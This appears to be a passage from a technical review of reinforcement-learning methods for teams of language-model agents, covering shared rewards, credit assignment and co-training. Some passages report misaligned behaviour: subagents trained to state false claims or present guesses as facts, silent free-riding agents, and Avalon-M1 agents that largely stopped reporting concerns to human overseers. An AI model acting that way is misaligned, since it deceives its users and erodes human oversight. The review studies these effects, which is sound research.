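The number of messages per team rose from 3.5 to 6.3, and nearly all of the later ones were broadcasts. Only 18% of teams had settled on one broadcast per agent, compared with about 80% after 200 updates in Jha and colleagues' experiment. Those teams also broadcast repeatedly before settling on one each, so the shorter run may have ended before its teams did the same.

In a small test on new problems, the trained team solved 26 of 32, or 81%, which is consistent with a true rate from about 65% to 91%. A smaller run of 50 updates, by the maintainers of Hugging Face's training library, reached 60.9% in a separate test. All these figures come from teams trained with a shared reward. They support the finding that a shared reward can teach a small model to share information, but they don't repeat the comparison with individual rewards.

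### Selection without planning

Training can favor an action because of its distant effects even if the model never considers them. For example, a subagent might learn to put a date beside every park because reports with dates led to better tables. It may add the dates out of habit, without predicting what the orchestrator will do, or because it predicts that the orchestrator will look for them. The shared reward reinforces the dates either way. The difference matters in unfamiliar situations, where a subagent acting out of habit keeps adding dates whether or not they still help, while one that plans looks for whatever action would now have the rewarded effect.

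Jha and colleagues' silent agents are an example of behavior that training selected, with little sign that the agents planned it. Late in training on individual rewards, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. The silent agents' teams succeeded about six percentage points less often. Silence thus helped the individual agent at its team's expense, as a strategic free-rider would expect.

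Yet the agents' written reasoning shows little sign of free-riding. Those that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in 1% of their turns, and in 47% they planned to send their number. Often they failed to send it because a teammate's message arrived during their first stretch of reasoning, and they turned to their inbox and never returned to the plan. Of the agents interrupted this way, 54% never sent their number, compared with 16% of the rest. The gap already existed near the start of training, and individual rewards provided no incentive to close it.

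The prompts provide further evidence that the agents followed the reward they were trained on, not the one described to them. Jha and colleagues used the same instructions in every condition with messages, so even agents trained on individual rewards read that the whole team shared one reward and that there was no bonus for being right individually. An agent that planned around the described reward would have sent its number, but these agents became less likely to send theirs.

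The shared reward did not produce much visible planning either. Near the start of training, an agent's first stretch of reasoning was typically at least 700 words long. By the end it was 65 words, and every agent sent its number before any message could interrupt it. The agents had learned a quick routine that didn't require thinking about what their teammates knew.

This evidence is limited because Jha and colleagues searched the reasoning for set phrases, which can miss the same idea in different words. A model can also respond to an incentive without writing about it, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model may be too weak to take its teammates into account when planning.

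A larger model showed more awareness of others. *Avalon-M1* trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a collective reward, in teams where a chief executive agent hires specialists. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate in its reasoning rose from 10% to nearly 60% during training. In one task, a specialist looked for a betting model in the shared workspace, found nothing, and asked the teammate building it how the work was going and offered to help.

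It is unclear whether the collective reward caused the increase. *Avalon-M1* has no comparison run with individual rewards, and the time limit for tasks rose during training, which gave specialists more opportunities to offer help.

An agent can also model other agents without acting for their benefit. In a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but a safe choice guarantees a smaller payoff, the share of agents that cooperated fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their reasoning, the agents forecast in detail how many others would cooperate and used those forecasts to justify the safe choice.

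### What limits planning

A subagent's context is narrow, so the North Island subagent may not know that a South Island subagent exists, in which case it can't plan around the other's mistakes. It can guess from a prompt about one island and a request for rows in a fixed format that someone will merge several reports. Training can also teach it the orchestrator's habits, such as trusting any report that cites an official source. But a narrow context limits planning more than it limits selection during training, which only requires that some reports happen to lead to higher scores.

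Noise in the score limits both. Reports A and B differ by 20 percentage points in final success. If they differed by one point, a developer would need about 400 times as many rollouts to detect the difference with the same confidence. Small or rare effects of a report's wording are therefore hard to find by trial and error during training. A model that can predict the orchestrator's reaction doesn't have to find them by chance, but training has to reinforce such predictions first, using the same noisy score. Planning also uses tokens, which a reward like the one in Jha and colleagues' experiment penalizes.

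Nothing that happens after the final score affects the update. If the user publishes the parks table and a reader later finds an error, the subagent's tokens receive no penalty. A subagent might leave a note in a shared file that helps with the next day's tasks, but ordinary policy-gradient training applies those tasks' scores only to the next day's tokens. Training on the task score therefore doesn't directly teach the model to plan for such effects, although it may already have learned to consider them in other training.

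Some behavior in *Avalon-M1* fits this pattern. In a test where agents could take control from a human committee, none did at any stage. Early in training, every team reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onward at most 7% of teams reported to the inspector or appealed to the committee. In a test about a cyberattack, reports to the humans in charge fell from 77% of runs to none. One hypothesis in *Avalon-M1* is that training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the team. The experiments don't isolate the cause, and in a third test, about a falsified safety report, reporting to a regulator fell and then largely recovered under the same training.

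### How to tell planning from habit

The most informative experiment would change the consequences of a report without retraining the subagent. Suppose a subagent learned in training to report areas in square kilometres because orchestrators often made conversion mistakes. A developer could add a line to the prompt saying that the orchestrator's software now reads only hectares. A subagent that plans for the orchestrator's needs should switch to hectares at once, while one that follows a habit should keep using square kilometres.

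A subagent might also switch because it treats the new line as an instruction. The prompt should therefore state a fact whose relevance the subagent has to infer. For example, it could state that the orchestrator has only a few hundred tokens left, without asking for a short report. Other prompts could state that the orchestrator checks every claim, or that nobody will read the report. If a subagent falsely claims to have used two sources, but only when it expects no check, the claim probably depends on a prediction about its reader.

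A developer could also train two subagents, each with an orchestrator that makes different mistakes, and then swap the orchestrators. If the subagents aren't told about the swap, both should keep their old style of report, whether or not they plan. If the prompt describes the new orchestrator and a subagent adapts its reports before any further training, it must be using some model of its reader.

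Written reasoning can support these tests but can't replace them. A subagent may predict the orchestrator's reaction in its reasoning, yet write the same report after a developer deletes the prediction and lets the subagent continue. In that case, the prediction didn't cause the choice. If deleting or reversing the prediction changes the report, the subagent was using the prediction to decide what to write.

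## Dividing credit among the orchestrator and its subagents

A shared score penalizes a subagent's accurate report whenever the rest of the team fails. To avoid this, a developer has to estimate how the final score would have changed if one subagent, message or decision had been different. A single rollout doesn't show that alternative outcome, but because the team is software, a developer can often return to an earlier point, change one thing and run the rest again.

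Four methods from 2026 work this way. SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, removes one subagent's work. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called C3 to replace one message. The other two methods change the orchestrator's plan. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edits a single field, and *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) resamples a whole stage.

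| Method | What it changes | What runs again | Tokens that receive the credit | Cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Removes one subagent's report | The orchestrator's answer | Everything that subagent wrote | Time per batch roughly doubles |
| C3 | Replaces one message | Everything after the message | Each version of the message | Several completions for every message scored |
| COLLATOR | Edits one field of the plan | Only the workers that the edit affects | The edited field | 21.6% more tokens |
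| E³-Orch | Resamples a milestone or a plan | Everything after it | The milestone or plan | Several extra rollouts per question |

### Shapley values

Crediting each subagent with the drop in the team's score when it is removed can produce credits that don't add up to that score if the subagents depend on each other. Suppose a team scores 0 with no subagents, 0.4 with subagent 1 alone, 0.2 with subagent 2 alone and 1.0 with both. Removing subagent 1 from the full team lowers the score by 0.8, and removing subagent 2 lowers it by 0.6. These credits add up to 1.4, more than the team scored, because each subagent gets full credit for the 0.4 that they achieve only together.

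The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this double counting. It imagines the workers joining one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order:

| Order | Worker 1 adds | Worker 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 joins first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Worker 2 joins first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The credits now add up to the team's score. For a set $N$ of $n$ workers, the credit of worker $m$ is

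$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $v(S)$ is the score of a team containing only the workers in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the workers in $S$ join before $m$.

Calculating Shapley credit exactly requires a score for every subset of subagents, which means 8 scores for three subagents and 1,024 for ten. It also assumes that the set of subagents is fixed. If the orchestrator spawns a third subagent because of something the first one reported, the third may never exist when the first is removed. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces lists Shapley credit over a changing set of agents as an open problem.

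### SHARP: removing one subagent

SHARP takes its name from Shapley values but approximates them with a single removal per subagent:

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the same rollout with subagent $m$'s contribution masked. In the two-worker example, this rule would give 0.8 and 0.6. The approximation is worse when subagents duplicate each other's work. If either of two subagents could have supplied the missing fact, masking one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, while Shapley values would give each of them half.

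A subagent's full reward is the sum of 0.9 times the shared score, 0.9 times the subagent's credit, and 0.1 times a score for making valid tool calls. The orchestrator's credit is proportional to the average of its subagents' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. SHARP then normalizes rewards separately for each agent, much as Dr. MAS does.

If its tool calls are flawless, a subagent receives a reward of 1.9 when the team answers correctly and would have failed without it, and 1.0 when the team would have succeeded anyway. When the team answers incorrectly, the subagent receives 0.1 if removing it would have made no difference and −0.8 if removing it would have made the answer correct.

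These rewards don't fix the problem with teams B and C in the parks example. Team B's report lists three real parks and one false entry, Te Urewera. Without the report, the orchestrator would have no information about the North Island and would probably fail, so the subagent earns 1.9 and training reinforces the whole report, including the false entry. Team C's subagent earns 0.1 for an accurate report, because removing it doesn't undo the orchestrator's mistake. Removing a report shows whether it was better than nothing, but not whether the subagent could have written a better one.

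*Who Deserves the Reward?* compares SHARP with MATPO, which uses only a shared score, on an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 5,975 MuSiQue questions. SHARP scored 50.8% on 200 held-out questions and MATPO scored 47.0%. Across four benchmarks, SHARP led by an average of 1.75 percentage points, a relative gain of about 6%. The paper's headline gain of 14% is relative to the average of four multi-agent baselines, one of which was untrained.

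In the main ablation, accuracy on MuSiQue was 47.6% when only the orchestrator received credit, 48.0% when only the subagents did, and 50.8% when both did. One percentage point is two questions, so the gains from crediting a single role are too small to interpret.

After training with SHARP, removing a subagent turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 4%. In the other 83%, it didn't change whether the answer was right, so most subagents received no information from this term.

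A more worrying example of a harmful subagent in the paper involves a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The reference answer is "Democratic-Republican". The subagent correctly reported that no formal parties existed at the time, the orchestrator repeated this, and the grader marked it wrong. Without the report, the orchestrator gave the expected answer, so SHARP penalizes the subagent for an accurate caveat. A shared score would also have penalized the caveat, but SHARP adds a further penalty for the subagent instance that wrote it.

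*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested removal in a simpler team, where a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, training with this credit beat training with a shared score by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models tested with GRPO. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, the results ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse.

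### C3: replacing one message

C3 compares a report with other reports that the same subagent could have written. For the North Island subagent, it would work as follows:

1. The team attempts the question, and the software records everything that each instance reads and writes.
2. The software returns to the point just before the report and samples several reports from the same context.
3. The orchestrator receives each report in turn, and the team finishes the task one or more times.
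4. The advantage of each report is its average final score minus the average for the other reports.

Suppose C3 samples two reports, one accurate and one that includes Te Urewera, which lead to success 70% and 30% of the time, as before. With enough completions, the reports' advantages approach +0.4 and −0.4. The orchestrator may still put areas in the wrong rows, but it can do so after either report, so its mistakes no longer count against the accurate one in particular.

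Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Search results can vary between runs, as long as the software draws them afresh in the same way each time. The guarantee fails if something outside the record affects the outcome, such as a file that a subagent changed and the software didn't restore.

They also note that removing a report by replacing it with an empty one puts the orchestrator in a situation it rarely meets, which causes an error that more rollouts don't reduce. The error is the same for every version of a report, so it doesn't change which version looks best, but it can distort comparisons between subagents.

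A critic, a second network trained to predict the final score, takes less compute than running the rest of the task. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested both approaches on a two-agent mathematics team, using 16 fresh completions per message as the reference. C3 ranked alternative messages using four completions each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference ranking. The critic, trained on the same data, reached 0.29. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest agreement the test could show.

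The two-agent team scored 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3, 74.5% with a shared score and 69.3% with a critic, averaged over five runs. All three methods used eight final answers per problem, but C3 needed 10 messages while the others needed 16, because C3 reused each plan for four solutions. The large gain came with answers limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, training with C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points across four benchmarks, and training with the critic improved on it by 1.2, with one run each.

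C3 becomes less useful in longer chains of agents. To check reliability, Chen, Sun and colleagues split each message's completions in half and compared the message rankings from the two halves. For the first message in the chain, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first message mattered less. The variance in score due to the choice of message fell from 0.077 to 0.003, while the variance due to chance, with four completions per message, rose from 0.023 to 0.049. At those values, the ten-agent team would need about 65 completions per message to make the two variances equal.

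### COLLATOR and E³-Orch: comparing plans

COLLATOR trains only the orchestrator, which writes a complete plan before any worker starts. The plan gives each worker a duty, a model size and a list of the workers whose output it will receive. During training, the software makes one random edit to a plan. It replaces a specific duty with a generic one, chooses a smaller model or deletes one connection between workers. It then runs the edited plan, reusing the stored output of every worker that the edit doesn't affect.

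Training makes the field's text in the higher-scoring plan, whether original or edited, more likely relative to its text in the other plan. The rest of the plan gets no credit from this comparison, although ordinary GRPO still applies to the plan as a whole. For example, if replacing "list parks active at the end of 2017" with a generic duty lowers the score, only the tokens of the original duty receive credit from the comparison.

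The main ablation compares the full method with GRPO alone, starting from the same model:

| Benchmark | GRPO alone | With edited plans | Change in worker tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.1% | 84.3% | −15.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.4% | 94.3% | −10.2% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 85.4% | 86.2% | −31.7% |

The token savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains, which on AQuA amount to two questions out of 254. The savings fit COLLATOR's design, because its reward includes a bonus for using fewer tokens and two of its three edits can reduce the tokens a plan uses. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Chen, Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the edited-plan comparison, accuracy fell below that of GRPO alone on all three benchmarks.

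E³-Orch also trains only the orchestrator, but lets it plan in stages. At each stage, the orchestrator sets a milestone, such as listing every park that was active in 2017, and then writes a plan that divides the milestone among frozen subagents. During training, the software resamples randomly chosen milestones and plans and reruns everything that follows, which includes the plan when a milestone is resampled.

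If $k$ of the $n$ rollouts that pass through a decision succeed, the decision's performance reward is the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in $n$ attempts. This gives 0.5 for no successes, 0.83 for one success in one attempt, 0.92 for two in four and almost 1 for four in four. The reward depends on the number of rollouts as well as the success rate, but it is only slightly higher for a decision that always works than for one that works half the time.

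The comparison is also less controlled than the branching suggests. Liu and colleagues compare a decision's cost only with that of alternatives that share its history, but they compare its performance with that of every decision of the same type on that question. A mediocre plan can therefore look good because the milestones before it went well.

Branching still helped. When Liu and colleagues replaced the branching rollouts with independent ones in the main ablation, average performance fell from 52.3% to 48.8% in mathematics, from 66.5% to 62.3% in simulated household and shopping tasks, and from 14.2% to 10.0% in research tasks. The subagents also used more tokens in all three areas.

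Liu and colleagues compare E³-Orch with Puppeteer, an earlier system in which a trained orchestrator assigns subtasks one at a time to a pool of agents. With the same orchestrator model and small subagents, Puppeteer scored 14.3% on the GAIA benchmark and E³-Orch scored 20.5%. The systems differ in both planning and credit assignment, so the gap doesn't show the effect of credit assignment alone. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces treats Puppeteer mainly as work on rewards and orchestration that offers only indirect evidence about credit assignment.

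### The subagent that was never spawned

It is especially hard to assign credit for the decision to spawn a subagent. If the orchestrator starts a fourth subagent to check the parks table, the rollout doesn't show what would have happened without the check.

Comparing teams that spawned a checker with teams that didn't can be misleading. Suppose the first three reports are incomplete half the time. A checker raises the success rate from 30% to 50% when the reports are incomplete, and from 90% to 95% when they are complete. The orchestrator spawns a checker after 90% of incomplete reports and 10% of complete ones. Teams with a checker then succeed 54.5% of the time and teams without one 84%, so spawning looks harmful even though it helps in both situations.

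Policy-gradient training avoids this error on average if the orchestrator sometimes spawns and sometimes doesn't in the same situation. After patchy reports, both choices score below the group's average, but spawning scores closer to it, so the expected update favors spawning. If the orchestrator always spawns, training has no outcomes from not spawning to learn from. Zhang makes the more general point that ordinary rollouts can't reveal the effect of a spawning decision unless they cover both options or the developer makes further assumptions.

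The direct way to measure a decision's effect is to stop at the decision and run both branches. In a separate survey of credit assignment, Zhang shows that the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of that effect if both start from the same restored state and share the same later policy, time limit and grader. Restoring only the text may not be enough, because the outcome can depend on something the logs leave out. Zhang constructs two such cases that would produce identical logs, although the action helps in one and harms in the other.

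Both branches have to run to the end of the task, and one of them includes the new subagent's entire run. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, the developer needs about 200 runs of each branch to measure the difference with a standard error of five percentage points. The developer doesn't need that precision for every decision in training, because errors partly cancel across many questions, but still has to spend compute on the extra branches.

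C3 samples alternatives from the current model, so it doesn't guarantee that both branches appear. If the model spawns a checker 99% of the time, four samples will usually all spawn one. A developer can force the missing choice, as COLLATOR does with its edits, though those edits never add or remove a worker. The result also applies only to the current team. A checker that is useless now because subagents are bad at checking may be worth running after they improve.

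### Does finer credit shorten a subagent's horizon?

Dividing credit more precisely doesn't, in general, make each subagent responsible only for its own work. Credit by removal subtracts the score without a subagent from the final score. Li and colleagues prove that this subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, as subtracting a fixed baseline does, provided that the score without the subagent doesn't depend on what the subagent wrote.

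In the previous section's example, teams succeed 60% of the time with report A and 80% with report B. Suppose they succeed 20% of the time with neither. Subtracting this baseline gives the reports credits of 0.4 and 0.6, and subtracting the average credit of 0.5 then gives −0.1 and +0.1, the same values as under the shared score. If report B does better because it falsely claims to have checked two sources, this credit reinforces the false claim as strongly as the shared score does.

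C3 also includes the effects of everything that follows a report in that report's credit. In the earlier example, a warning about Te Urewera led the orchestrator to spawn a checker, which removed a wrong row from the South Island list. Alternative reports without the warning rarely lead to that check, so teams with those reports score lower, and C3 credits the warning with the difference.

SHARP is a partial exception because its masked rollout keeps the other agents' interactions. If the checker's report remains after the software masks the warning, the wrong row disappears with or without the warning, so the warning gets no marginal credit for the check. The score without the subagent then depends on what the subagent wrote, so the proof doesn't apply. But SHARP's shared term, which has the same weight as its credit term, still counts the check in full.

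Finer-grained credit could even make a subagent more sensitive to the later effects of its report. C3 holds everything before the report fixed and averages over what comes after, so training can detect weaker effects of the report's wording from the same number of rollouts, including the effect of sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

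## Training the orchestrator alone or training every role

A developer who trains only the orchestrator uses the final score to update its weights and keeps the subagents' weights fixed, so the developer doesn't need to work out how much credit each subagent deserves. Co-training updates both roles in the same run, so each can adapt to the other but has to learn while the other is changing.

### Frozen subagents in PARL

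Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its Agent Swarm with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). According to *Kimi K2.5*, the subagents run on fixed intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. They carry out subtasks and report back, but training treats their reports as observations, like search results, and computes the update only from the orchestrator's own tokens.

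In the formula for the probability of a team rollout, the subagents' factors no longer depend on the weights $\theta$ being trained. They therefore become part of $E(\tau)$, the probability of everything from outside the model, and drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^0 \mid s_t^0)\Big].$$

The sum over instances has disappeared, leaving only instance 0, the orchestrator. The score $R(\tau)$ still depends on everything the subagents did. (PARL's reward also includes temporary bonuses for spawning subagents and for completed subtasks, which shrink to zero during training.)

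Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. One is ambiguous credit, since whether an answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent worked. The other is that training both roles together can be unstable. In Moonshot's run, accuracy rose smoothly as the orchestrator learned to do more work in parallel. But the description of PARL includes no run with trained subagents, so it doesn't show how much freezing contributed to that smoothness.

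Credit for the orchestrator is also noisy when the subagents are frozen. If the orchestrator puts the 2017 date in its prompt and a frozen subagent overlooks it, the low score still makes the tokens of a good prompt less likely. But a frozen subagent overlooks the date at a fixed rate, so more rollouts give a better estimate of how well the prompt works, whereas in co-training the rate keeps changing.

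### What the orchestrator learns about its subagents

A frozen subagent is not updated on the final score, so this training does not reward it for any consequences of its actions, immediate or distant, although its earlier training may have rewarded it for distant ones.

The orchestrator, meanwhile, learns which requests work with these particular subagents. If they often overlook a date at the start of a long prompt but rarely miss one in the last line, prompts that end with the date lead to better tables. Training then makes such prompts more common, though another model might read them differently.

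The final score can also change the reports by changing the orchestrator's prompts. In an earlier example, the orchestrator left a cell blank whenever a report expressed doubt, and a shared reward trained the subagents to present guesses as facts. With frozen subagents, the same score could train the orchestrator to ask for "one figure per cell, no comments". The reports would then stop mentioning doubts, even though the subagents' weights hadn't changed. A developer could at least find that request by reading the prompts, which is easier than finding a new habit in the subagents' weights.

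### Replacing the subagents

An orchestrator's learned behavior can become wasteful when a later checkpoint replaces its subagents. Suppose a subagent's report is accurate 60% of the time, a checker corrects half of the inaccurate reports, and the final table is correct whenever the report is accurate or corrected. The checker's extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.05. Spawning a checker raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, for a net gain of 0.15. If a new checkpoint writes accurate reports 96% of the time, the checker raises the success rate only to 98%, for a net loss of 0.03. The orchestrator would keep spawning checkers until further training changed this behavior.

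Moonshot replaced subagents in this way during training, starting with small ones and later moving to larger ones. It did so for efficiency, but the change also gave the orchestrator a chance to adjust to more capable subagents. A developer who swaps the subagents after training has to test whether the orchestrator's learned habits still help. The number of subagents can change too, and Zhang notes in a survey of orchestration traces that there is little research on whether an orchestrator trained with one number performs well with another.

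One precaution is to train the orchestrator with subagents of different skill levels. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for a planner, a model that writes one plan before a separate executor starts work. It uses two frozen executors with the same architecture and pretraining, an expert that had already trained on the tasks and a novice. With only one executor, the planner's reward can be misleading, because a capable executor may finish a task despite a poor plan.

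Each executor attempts the task with and without the plan. If the plan doesn't raise an executor's completion rate, the planner earns nothing from that executor. If it does, the planner earns

$$(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, $m$ is the number it took with the plan, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the bonus for saving steps. The planner's reward is the sum for the two executors, plus a point for correct format. One consequence of this rule is that when the expert can complete a task without help, no plan can earn anything from it, not even one that halves the number of steps. Only the novice's results then separate good plans from bad ones.

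The planner also helped executors that it hadn't trained with. In Si and colleagues' tests on simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, it raised GPT-4.1's average score from 75.5 to 82.2 and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. Much of what the planner learned was therefore about the tasks rather than the two executors it trained with. The gains can't be attributed to using two executors alone, because the planner had first learned to imitate plans written by stronger models. An orchestrator may also transfer less well, because it reads its subagents' reports, which this planner never does, and so has more opportunities to rely on their habits.

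The same experiments suggest how much a developer can lose by leaving weak subagents untrained. All four average scores below come from executors based on Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model:

| Executor | Without planner | With trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the tasks | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 87.6 |

Training the executor alone added 43 points, while adding the planner alone added 20. Si and colleagues report that training the planner took about an eighth as long as reinforcement learning on the executor. But a good plan could not make up for most of the skill the untrained executor lacked. The planner and executor were trained separately, so the table doesn't show whether training them together would have done better.

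### Co-training with separate models

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained an orchestrator and a subagent with separate weights, both starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model. Their method, M-GRPO, gives each role its own reward and its own baseline. If $F$ is 1 for a valid format, $C$ is the correctness of the final answer and $J$ is another language model's rating of the subagent's work, the rewards are

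$$R_{\text{orchestrator}} = 0.1F + 0.9C,$$

$$R_{\text{subagent}} = 0.1F + 0.4C + 0.5J.$$

An output with an invalid format earns 0, whatever the other terms are.

The judge's rating can correct the mistakes that a shared score made with the four North Island reports. Suppose the judge gives 1 to an accurate report and 0 to one that lists Te Urewera, and that these four reports make up the whole group:

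| Team | Report | Final answer | Subagent's reward | Subagent's advantage | Advantage under a shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate | Correct | 1.0 | +1.41 | +1 |
| B | False fourth park | Correct | 0.5 | −0.16 | +1 |
| C | Accurate | Wrong | 0.6 | +0.16 | −1 |
| D | False fourth park | Wrong | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1 |

Training now slightly discourages the false report in team B and slightly encourages the accurate one in team C. This depends entirely on the judge. If the judge misses Te Urewera and rates all four reports 1, the advantages are the same as under the shared score.

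The subagent's reward still depends on the final answer because it includes $C$. Hong and colleagues argue that more weight on $C$ would make the updates noisier, while more weight on $J$ would let the subagent improve its ratings without helping the team. They call the balance between the weights of 0.4 and 0.5 crucial, but their ablations don't test other weights.

The number of subagent runs varies between team rollouts, which makes fixed-size training batches awkward to assemble. M-GRPO fixes the number at eight, which Hong and colleagues chose to cover about 99% of rollouts. The software duplicates some runs at random if a rollout has fewer than eight and drops some if it has more. With eight attempts at each question, every batch contains eight orchestrator sequences and 64 subagent sequences per question.

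This gives each team the same weight in the subagents' baseline, so large teams can't dominate it. But a team that calls one subagent contributes eight copies of the same run. One lucky search then counts eight times as much as a search by a team that made eight calls. Training with this alignment reached higher rewards than an earlier version without it. The earlier version also used rollouts from outdated weights, so it isn't clear how much the alignment itself helped.

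Hong and colleagues trained in two stages, first on easy questions to teach the answer format and then on harder ones. In the second stage, they compared co-training with training the orchestrator alone. Co-training did better throughout on all three benchmarks, GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, with each result averaged over three evaluation runs. Co-training also had the highest training rewards, followed by training the orchestrator alone and then by a single agent that did all the work. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

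This is fairly direct evidence against freezing the subagent, with two complications. The frozen subagent had already trained in the first stage, so the experiment tests when to stop training it, not whether to train it at all. The co-trained subagent also learned from the judge's ratings, which the other team never used, so its advantage could have come from this extra information rather than from the two roles adapting to each other. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a subagent on the judge's ratings while the orchestrator stays frozen, then combine it with a separately trained orchestrator.

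### Co-training with one shared score

Xu and colleagues trained the orchestrator and subagents on one shared score, using the same weights for both roles. After training, the orchestrator spawned an average of 14.1 subagents per task, up from 7.2, and each subagent took 6.2 turns, up from 2.9. The subagents also opened more of the pages they found instead of relying on search snippets. The score for correct cells on WideSearch rose from 31.2% to 40.0%. Before training, this score fell when the orchestrator used ten subagents in parallel, perhaps because it couldn't reconcile conflicting reports, but after training it kept rising up to ten subagents.

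To find out which role mattered, Xu and colleagues replaced the trained model with the original one in one role at a time. Using the trained model only as orchestrator or only as subagent gave similar gains in correct cells, and using it in both roles gave the best result. For complete rows, the trained model was more useful as a subagent, which makes sense because one wrong cell makes the whole row wrong.

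Xu and colleagues conclude that joint training is necessary for the best performance, but this experiment can't establish that. They swapped the models only at evaluation, and all the trained weights came from a run that had updated both roles. An orchestrator trained from the start with frozen subagents might have learned to compensate for their weaknesses. The swap does show that the trained orchestrator kept some of its gains when paired with subagents it hadn't trained with.

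In another ablation, Xu and colleagues kept the number of training questions fixed and varied their type. A mixture of broad questions, which require large tables, and deep questions, which require several linked searches, worked better than either type alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that broad questions teach the model to coordinate subagents and deep questions teach it to search. If so, a developer who trains both roles together needs tasks that exercise both.

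Two details of the update also affect what each role learns. Xu and colleagues average over a team's instances, so the orchestrator accounts for one quarter of the team's weight with three subagents and one eleventh with ten. As teams grow, the shared model learns less from each rollout about delegation and more about searching. The software also excludes from training any subagent that exceeded its limit on turns or context if the team's final answer has a valid format, so that a failed search doesn't receive credit for a good answer. This exclusion is a crude form of role-specific credit, since the method otherwise gives every token the same advantage.

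In *Avalon-M1*, where the chief executive and the specialists trained together, the specialists increasingly planned to help their teammates or offered to. If the specialists had been frozen, their behavior could have changed this way only in response to different prompts or circumstances.

### Stability and cost

The evidence on stability partly supports Moonshot's concern. One of Feng and colleagues' jointly trained search teams collapsed under plain GRPO, but normalizing each role's advantages separately prevented the collapse. Xu and colleagues found that training became severely unstable when subagents could spawn their own subagents, so they allowed only one level of delegation and trained the resulting two-level team successfully with a single shared score. Instability therefore depends on the normalization and the team's structure as well as on how many roles the developer trains.

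Training only the orchestrator, with the subagents frozen, can also reduce accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' web-search experiment, it reduced accuracy slightly more than joint training did.

Zhang describes training only the orchestrator as the option that needs the least compute, but skipping the subagents' updates may not account for most of the saving. Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train a four-billion-parameter model, and generating rollouts took nearly 90% of the time in each training step. Frozen subagents still have to generate their part of every rollout. In a system with the same proportions, skipping the updates for both roles would save a little over 10% of the time, and skipping only the subagents' updates would save less. Moonshot's use of small subagents early in training reduces the compute needed for rollouts.

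Training separate models also takes more hardware and engineering work. Hong and colleagues used two 32-GPU clusters for their multi-agent team, one for each role, and one 32-GPU cluster for the single-agent baseline. The team's clusters exchanged rewards through a shared database, and neither needed the other's gradients. Zhang notes that training each role separately also requires separate stores of rollouts, and considers this the hardest arrangement to engineer.

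### Performance and adaptation

No experiment described here compares all these approaches on the same tasks with the same models. The Agent Swarm uses a model with about a trillion parameters, while Xu and colleagues use one with four billion, and the two systems also differ in their rewards, tools and training questions. A small model has more to learn about searching, so freezing a small subagent probably hurts performance more. If the subagent already searches well, teaching the orchestrator when to delegate may matter more than training the subagent further.

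Co-training can also help when both roles are competent but use different conventions. Suppose the subagents report areas without naming the unit, so the orchestrator has to assume one. The team's average score is 0.9 if both roles use square kilometres, 0.7 if both use hectares (which must be converted for the final table), and 0.5 if they use different units. At the start, each role independently uses square kilometres 40% of the time, so the average score is about 0.64.

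If the subagents are frozen, the orchestrator does best by always assuming square kilometres, but this raises the average only to 0.66. In co-training, each role's shift towards square kilometres increases the other's reward for doing the same, and the team can reach 0.9. But co-training doesn't always find the better convention. If both roles start at 30%, each scores slightly higher with hectares, and the team settles at 0.7.

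This problem largely disappears if the frozen subagent follows instructions well, because the orchestrator can name the unit in its prompt. The remaining drawback of freezing is that there are things the subagents can't do, however the orchestrator words its request.

### Alternating updates

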